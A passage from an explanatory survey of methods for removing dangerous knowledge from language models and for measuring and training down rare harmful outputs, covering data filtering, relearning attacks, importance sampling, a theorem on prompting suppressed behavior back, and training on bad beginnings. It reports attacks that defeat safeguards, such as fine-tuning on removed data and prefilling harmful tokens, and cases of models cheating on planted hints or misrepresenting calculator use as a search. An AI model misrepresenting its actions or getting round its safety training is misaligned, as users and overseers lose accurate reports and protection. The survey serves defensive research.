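Here *N* is the noise, β its scale, and α the degree of damage. More damage makes the hidden knowledge harder to recover, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% as much computation as retraining. The evidence from a real pretrained model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the general exam score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the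 small amount of repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of the weights is never to train on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for the biology that WMDP tests. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. A simple program searches every training document for these terms, and more than 90% pass without further checks.
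2. A small classifier reads the documents that contain at least two of the terms and removes those it judges to be about the dangerous topics.

The whole process used less than 1% of the computation for training. They also tried a stricter version that dropped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. On multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

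Researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers that the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

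Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper, filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the information comes from. But an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract defeated every combination of defenses. The researchers note that a person who can look up the right paper may not need the model much. A company that hosts a filtered model could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied knowledge, by connecting it to a restricted library only for trusted users.

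Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a few sentences about medicine can appear in a text about something else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and did so more reliably than an unfiltered one.

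With filtering, the developer must choose what to remove before training and needs a separate model for each group of users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, address this by adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off left a model that performed much like one trained without that subject. A company could therefore host one model and give different users different abilities, as it can with selection. With the module off, fine-tuning restored the model's knowledge of the subject about as slowly as in a filtered model.

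### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filters miss some documents, and a model can piece together part of a subject from what remains. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi tested whether also training against the subject during pretraining works better than filtering alone. They removed the documents most closely related to medicine from a web dataset, up to 20% of its tokens. They then trained on the rest, taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

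They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much higher each model's loss on medical questions was than the unfiltered model's, before fine-tuning.

| Method | Increase in medical loss | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
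|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model showed the least medical knowledge, yet it recovered that knowledge with about a fourteenth of the data that the DETER model needed. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. DETER hardly affected how well the model predicted general text, but it raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

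Gradient ascent usually gives shallow results when developers apply it to a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it works better during pretraining because ordinary training keeps rebuilding useful predictions while the ascent steps oppose medical ones. Optimizers keep running averages of past updates, and DETER's use of separate averages for ordinary and ascent steps mattered a lot. When the two kinds of step shared averages, the model at first seemed far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

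In absolute terms, the protection is still small. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and one modern H100 chip could process them in less than a minute. But on medical questions, the DETER model still did worse than the filtered one after an attack about eight times as long. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested a much larger model on factual questions. Predicting medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model does is an easier target, since a model can probably get part of the way by learning how such papers are written.

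### The cost of relearning

Whether a capability counts as removed depends on how hard someone tries to bring it back. A model trained on filtered data might still lack the capability after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning but regain it after 100,000. Reporting how much computation, data and skill recovery takes is more informative than reporting only whether the capability was removed.

These costs can differ greatly for the same model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation for one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* costs less than $100. The training data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

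Fine-tuning can undo data filtering when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models. But most viral protein sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for at most $79, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Larger models needed more computation to recover. The 650-million-parameter model took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, and the largest took 14 to 24 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Each size was trained only once, but if the trend continues, undoing a filter could become expensive for much larger models.

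Deeb and Roger object that relearning time alone doesn't show whether an unlearned model had kept the knowledge. It needs to be compared with the time a model that never saw the data takes to learn it. If the unlearned model is faster, as the formerly bilingual model was, its weights still held something useful.

Slow relearning, however, doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. DETER models learn medicine more slowly than models trained without most of the medical text, so part of their resistance may come from weights that are hard to train on medicine. That resistance is still useful if the aim is to make misuse harder, but researchers need the test with separate facts to find out what the weights contain. Measurements of how hard a capability is to relearn also reflect only the attacks tried so far, and a better attack may take less effort.

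### Skills that follow from general ability

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge that comes from an identifiable set of documents. Deeb and Roger say their test doesn't cover a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide it into independent pieces, retrain the model on some and check whether the others return. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that dangerous capabilities can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge. In that case, no document would look dangerous enough to remove.

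Results from the protein models are mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of viruses out of the training data, the models mostly got worse at predicting those families' sequences and stayed about as good at predicting the others. This suggests that the knowledge was specific to each family. The ability to predict how a mutation changes a protein carried over more from non-viral proteins to viral ones. Fine-tuning a filtered model on this task with only non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still did better, so filtering had removed only part of the skill.

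Lee and colleagues slowed relearning when they removed multiplication and division from small models that could still add and subtract. But a more capable model might work out multiplication as repeated addition. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes to test for this by removing a scientific result, along with everything that leads directly to it, and asking the model to derive it again from more basic principles.

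Filtering seems to impair larger models more, which is encouraging for removing dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion. Neither result shows what happens when a model can work out the missing material by reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities, so a developer may not know what to filter.

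Computer security is a hard case, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one. Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module that they could switch off, but they measured the effect by how well the model predicted research papers on the subject. A model that predicts those papers badly might still find flaws in code.

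## How rare bad behaviors survive selection

Many bad behaviors don't depend on knowledge that a developer could remove. A model that writes fluent, agreeable text can also flatter its users or invent a source. Developers usually try to make these outputs rare and catch the ones that remain. How rare they need to be depends on how many people use the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability per message occurs about 2,500 times a day.

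### What a filter leaves behind

Exponential tilting never brings a bad output's probability to zero, but it can make the output extremely rare. Suppose a harmful answer has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, and a scorer rates it one point below every other answer. Tilting at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability to about 1 in 7,400, and a temperature of 0.1 lowers it to about 1 in 22 million. If the scorer recognizes every harmful answer, the remaining probability hardly matters.

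A perfect filter can eliminate harmful answers entirely if it is allowed to refuse. Best-of-n must return one of its samples, so even with a perfect scorer it returns a harmful answer when all n samples are harmful. On a prompt that produces harmful answers 90% of the time, best-of-3 returns one 73% of the time.

Real filters miss some bad outputs. Let *p* be the base rate of bad outputs and *m* the share of them that the filter misses. If the program refuses whenever the filter objects, users see bad outputs at a rate of *pm*. If the program instead draws again until an output passes, and the filter never rejects a good output, the rate is

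$$\frac{pm}{1 - p + pm}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *m* = 0.05, both rates are about 1 in 20,000, or 50,000 bad outputs in a billion queries. Drawing again replaces only the outputs the filter caught. If the filter always misses the same kinds of output, they get through at the same rate no matter how many times the program draws again.

A second filter helps only if it catches what the first one misses:

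| Method | Remaining rate | Bad outputs in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tilt at temperature 0.5, perfect scorer | 1 in 7,400 | 135,000 |
| Tilt at temperature 0.1, perfect scorer | 1 in 22 million | 45 |
| Perfect filter that may refuse | 0 | 0 |
| One filter that misses 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Two such filters with independent misses | 1 in 400,000 | 2,500 |
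| Two filters, where the second misses 40% of what the first missed | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Two filters that miss the same outputs | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |

Because most outputs are harmless, a stricter filter can block more good outputs than bad ones. Over a billion queries, a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs would block about 10 million of them while catching 950,000 bad ones.

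Further selection can also make the bad outputs that a filter missed more frequent. Suppose best-of-16 is applied to the outputs that pass the filter, and the scorer ranks the missed ones highest. Best-of-16 can make an output up to 16 times as likely, so their rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,250, close to the rate before filtering.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that filtering with a limited budget leaves a "harm floor". One of their filters draws up to 64 outputs per prompt and returns the one that looks least risky. With Llama 3.2 3B, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% with one draw to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. With a 120-billion-parameter model, the corresponding shares were 24%, 12% and 9%.

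This leveling-off is weak evidence of a general limit. Both the filter and the judge of harm relied largely on keywords, so the remaining cases may only reflect disagreements between the two sets of rules. The filters also had to return one of the model's outputs, and a filter that could refuse could have reached zero. The paper's theory assumes that alignment never reduces an output's probability to zero, but this is true of any softmax model, however it is trained.

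### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Safety tests often draw only one output per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such tests miss. It uses 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details.

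They gave these requests to five small open models that developers had trained to refuse them. They first recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Then they drew 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. A language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

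| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per request, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

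A request counts in the last column if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. Someone who sent a request with only one harmful answer would have about a 0.01% chance of seeing such an answer if they sent it once, so these percentages don't measure a user's chance of getting a harmful answer.

Counting requests in this way also makes the result very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The Olmo result limits how common false alarms can be. If every harmful answer attributed to Olmo were a false alarm, spread evenly over the requests, the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms alone couldn't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the judge might raise more of them on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

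### Estimating rates without waiting for the event

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of not appearing among them. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

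Let π<sub>base</sub> be the model under test, *q* the altered model, and *h*(*y*) equal to 1 if output *y* is harmful and 0 if it is not. After drawing *k* outputs from *q*, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

The fraction is the output's probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model makes an output 2,000 times as likely, each appearance of that output counts as 1/2,000 of an event.

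Suppose the original model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, and the altered model raises it to 20% by making every harmful wording 2,000 times as likely. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate of the original rate is 100 / (500 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 9% of the true rate. Matching that accuracy with samples from the original model would take about 1.25 million of them, and 500 would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

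The actual gain is much smaller because an altered model doesn't raise the probability of every harmful answer equally. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with probability 0.005%. The altered model gives A 20% of the time but B only 0.01% of the time. About 95% of sets of 500 samples contain no B, and their estimate is half the true rate. Most of the other sets contain one B, which counts as half an event and pushes the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct when averaged over many sets, but nearly every single set gives a wrong one, and the error may not be visible in the samples.

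To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues kept the altered model close to the original. They created the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations, then mixed the two models' next-token probabilities. They chose the strength of these changes by searching on a tenth of the requests. With these precautions, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to ordinary questions.

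The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm the lowest estimates. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to one request was 5 in a trillion. Harmful answers to that request may be that rare, or the altered model may have seldom produced the kind the original would give.

The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Another language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping their meaning and not trying to get around the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the most harmful rewrite. So a low rate for one wording is weak evidence that the rate will be low when the same request is worded differently.

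Yang, Mittal and colleagues try to estimate the probability of rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They point out that the method of Angell's group needs examples of the bad behavior, which can be hard to collect if the behavior is very rare. Their own method trains a copy of the model toward the event, and limits the training when the weights of the samples become too uneven. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation for training. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. Most of these gains come from events such as the appearance of a certain token, which were chosen because their true probability can be calculated. Harmful conduct is harder to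 define than these events, and it is harder to steer a model toward it.

Liu and colleagues use the unaltered model. Their program generates many replies in parallel, each with a weight, and periodically groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to end badly. It copies replies in the rare groups and drops some in the common ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If it splits a partial reply of weight 1/100 into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/1,000. The total weight of the bad replies is then a correct estimate, on average, of how often the model produces them. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change its average.

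### From small tests to deployment

A developer also needs to predict how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts to forecast how often the worst prompt in a large deployment will produce the bad behavior. They estimate this rate for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the trend among the ten highest rates.

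If *Q*(*n*) is the highest rate to expect among *n* prompts, the trend has the form

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-s}$$

where *C* and *s* come from fitting a straight line to the ten rates after taking logarithms. Suppose −log *Q* halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in 9 million tries, then the worst of 1,000 does so once in 3,000, the worst of 10,000 once in 55, and the worst of 100,000 once in 7. Nobody who ran 100 prompts once each would see any sign of this.

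In their main test, Jones and colleagues prompted two Claude models and the base versions of both for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts.

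Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

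Even if no single prompt is likely to produce a bad behavior, small risks add up over many prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. This is reasonable for ordinary use soon after a test, but not when people adapt their prompts to the model. They also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the test's size, so forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

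OpenAI has compared its forecasts of model misbehavior with what happened after release. To make a forecast, it takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). An automated grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies, and the same grader examines real conversations after release. Across several GPT-5-series models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

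The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned its occasional use of a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. Across the 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

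Outside researchers, who can't see private conversations, can do something similar with public ones. OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions made from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were within about a factor of 11 of the rate in real use.

OpenAI doesn't expect this approach to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured in real use also can't reveal cases that the grader misses, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses one kind of deception, the two numbers will agree but both be too low.

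### Prompting a behavior back

The rate of a bad behavior depends on what comes before it in the conversation. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, any behavior that training has made rare but not removed can be brought back by some prompt.

They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

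$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component *P*<sub>−</sub> before any prompt. As the model reads a text, Bayes' rule updates the odds between the two components:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_- \text{ after the text}}{\text{weight of } P_+ \text{ after the text}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(\text{text})}{P_+(\text{text})}$$

Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of context is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After six sentences, the odds are even. After eight, the bad component has 99% of the weight. Reducing its initial weight by a factor of a thousand would delay this by only three sentences.

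The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The bad component has a fixed weight α above zero.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However much text has gone before, each further sentence written by the bad component favors it over the good one by more than β nats on average.
- The bad component keeps behaving badly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score of its next sentence is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

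For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In the example, β is log 10, or 2.3, and with ε = 0.01 the formula gives about nine sentences. Best-of-n adds only (log *n*)/β to this length, even with a scorer that always picks the best-behaved output. Best-of-16 adds 1.2 sentences, and best-of-1,000 adds three.

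These assumptions require much more than a positive probability of bad behavior. For example, if a model ignores its context and writes a bad sentence one time in a million, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it requires a component that keeps writing bad sentences and has a fixed weight above zero. Any such component would make long runs of bad sentences more likely than they are in this model. The theorem covers coherent behaviors, such as those of a hostile character that the model can recognize and continue. It also doesn't imply that a prompt can supply missing knowledge. If a developer has kept a subject out of the weights, a prompt might bring out a malicious character who knows nothing about it.

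Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. Llama 2 13B Chat served as the good component, and a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable served as the bad one. The two remained distinguishable by roughly 20 nats per sentence as the text grew longer. When the chat model read text in the disagreeable style, its predictions moved toward those of the fine-tuned copy, and its own behavior turned negative after about three sentences, close to the length the theory suggested. The results were similar for a second behavior, opposition to immigration.

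The experiment supports the idea that context accumulates as evidence about who is writing, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned copy matches anything inside the original model. Both behaviors are also attitudes, which may be easier to bring back than detailed help with a crime. The chat model sometimes resisted the style instead of continuing it. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so Wolf and colleagues' guarantee of the same effect requires a longer total prompt.

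A model that had only been pretrained had a β about a fifth as large as the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that, if this difference holds generally, training a model to behave well may make the bad component rarer but also easier to tell apart from the rest, so each sentence of context shifts the odds further.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the updating rule more directly. It derived a formula for how a model's predictions should change as its prompt includes more examples, if the model learns approximately by Bayes' rule. The formula accurately predicted when examples would make suppressed behaviors return in real instruction-trained models. This is better evidence for gradual updating than the stand-ins provide, although a model can fit the formula without consisting of two separate writers.

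The theorem on best-of-n doesn't cover filtering when the program may refuse to answer. If a context raises the rate of bad outputs to 50%, a perfect filter still lets none through. If the filter misses 5% of them, bad outputs get through in 2.5% of queries when the program refuses after the filter rejects an output, and in 4.8% when it draws again until something passes. Refusing therefore nearly halves the rate of bad outputs here, though it makes almost no difference when bad outputs are rare.

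## Training rare behaviors down

A filter has to catch a bad output every time the model produces it. Training could make the model produce that output less often, including on prompts nobody has checked. But on-policy reinforcement learning gets weaker as the output gets rarer, because it trains only on replies the model has sampled.

### Why the training signal fades

If a bad output has a probability of one in a million, a training run that samples 100,000 replies has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that without such a sample, training can lower the output's probability only indirectly, by making other outputs more likely or similar ones less likely.

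A toy model shows how slow this gets. It has two answers, an ordinary one that scores 0 and a harmful one that scores −1, with one adjustable logit each. If the harmful answer has probability *p*, the average reinforcement-learning update with a step size of 1 lowers its log-odds by 2*p*(1 − *p*). For small *p*, this means that 1/*p* grows by about 2 per update:

$$\frac{1}{p_t} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + 2t$$

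Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about 4,500 updates. The next factor of ten takes 45,000, and the one after that 450,000. Nearly all of this time is spent waiting for the harmful answer to be sampled, since a single update against it cuts its odds by a factor of 7.4.

With a heavier penalty, training reduces a rare harmful answer faster. If the answer scored −100 instead of −1, training would need a hundredth as many updates on average. But Zhao and colleagues note that such changes usually make the model's average answers worse, and an output that never appears in the samples gets no penalty.

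Updates for rare good answers are weak for the same reason, as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also shows. To strengthen them, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing the logarithm of the probability of scoring above a threshold, averaged over many thresholds. The logarithm divides each threshold's update by the probability of passing it, so the update for a threshold that the model passes once in 1,000 tries is multiplied by 1,000. This method doesn't help with rare bad outputs. The model passes a threshold set at the harmful answer's score whenever it avoids that answer, which it already does almost every time, so dividing by that probability hardly increases the update.

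### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs. The second model aims at a tilt of the main model's current distribution, with the sign reversed so that low scores gain probability:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(y)/\beta}$$

At a temperature of 0.05, the toy model's harmful answer would get 99.8% of this distribution even if its probability under the main model were one in a million. Each training step works as follows:

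1. The second model, which can start as a copy of the main one, writes several replies to a prompt.
2. The program weights each reply by its probability under the tilted distribution divided by its probability under the second model, much as researchers do when they measure rare outputs.
3. The weighted replies train the second model to match the tilted distribution more closely.
4. The main model writes its own replies and learns from their scores as usual. The same update also lowers the probability of the second model's weighted replies.

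With *w* for the weight on the bad replies, the update to the main model is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

If the second model always finds the harmful answer, the odds of that answer fall by a constant factor with each update. In the toy model with *w* = 0.1, lowering them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million takes about 35 updates, compared with about 500,000 for reinforcement learning alone.

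The researchers first tried RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a very small model, which completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens. With such short outputs, they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average score.

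The next experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with replies of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with replies of up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with adversarial ones, and a reply counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a very low threshold. The baselines were two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO and REINFORCE), REINFORCE with a heavier penalty for low scores, and a version of RePULSe that looked for bad replies among the main model's own samples. Every method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

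For both models, RePULSe improved the trade-off between the rate of bad replies and the average score minus a KL penalty. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a harmful request, although the researchers tested only ten requests.

These tests don't show that RePULSe works on one-in-a-million behaviors in realistic replies. The researchers checked 50,000 replies from each trained SmolLM model and 10,000 from each Llama model, too few to measure such a rate. The same reward model defined bad replies in training and in testing, so anything it overlooked would be missed in both. RePULSe did well only when training was close to finished. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer, it fell far behind baselines that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect that a model that starts with very few bad outputs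 may give the second model little to learn from.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

Missing samples also affect which part of a reply safety training changes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens in models of that time. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Further into a harmful answer, its token probabilities were much closer to those of the pretrained model. When the researchers made the pretrained model's replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful ones fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

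The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its beginning times the probability of continuing harmfully from there. Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by reducing only the probability of the beginning. Once a model nearly always refuses from the first word, harmful beginnings rarely appear in its samples, so reinforcement learning has little chance to correct what follows them. Supervised training doesn't normally correct it either, because people rarely write examples in which a refusal starts halfway through a harmful answer.

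The second factor matters once something bypasses the refusal. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. Six fine-tuning steps on a set of 100 harmful examples also raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply.

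To make the training reach deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations then fell to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 4.5% when it was given 40. If ordinary sampling produced a similar five-token beginning in one reply out of 10,000, harmful replies would fall from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 360,000, even though the beginning would be as common as before. The model remained vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data.

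Later work supports the idea that training can reach deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between positions 20 and 100 of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already have much of what they need to recover partway through a harmful reply. Its experiments inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal activations at the marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly further into the reply.

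### Reinforcement learning from bad beginnings

He, Jiang and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026). They started from two kinds of models deliberately made to misbehave. The narrow-trigger model cheats on multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt contains a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as fake grading code or a claim that a Stanford professor chose (E). The broad-trigger model was fine-tuned on insecure code and shows emergent misalignment without such a cue. For instance, it may suggest expired medications when a user says "I feel bored".

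Their method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), starts by sampling 50 replies to each training prompt from the misbehaving model and keeping the bad ones. During training, the model answers each prompt from the start and also continues from two bad replies cut off at random points. The scorer rates only the new text, and the algorithm compares each continuation with others from the same starting point. Bad beginnings therefore appear throughout training, even if the model now rarely writes them itself. A supervised warm-up, if needed, comes before this stage.

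For the cheating model, He and colleagues compared PEARL with four main alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. Gradient ascent trained the model against the cheating examples. Plain reinforcement learning with GRPO rewarded right answers and penalized the planted ones. Prefix-SFT, a supervised version of PEARL, used the same bad beginnings, each followed by a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer.

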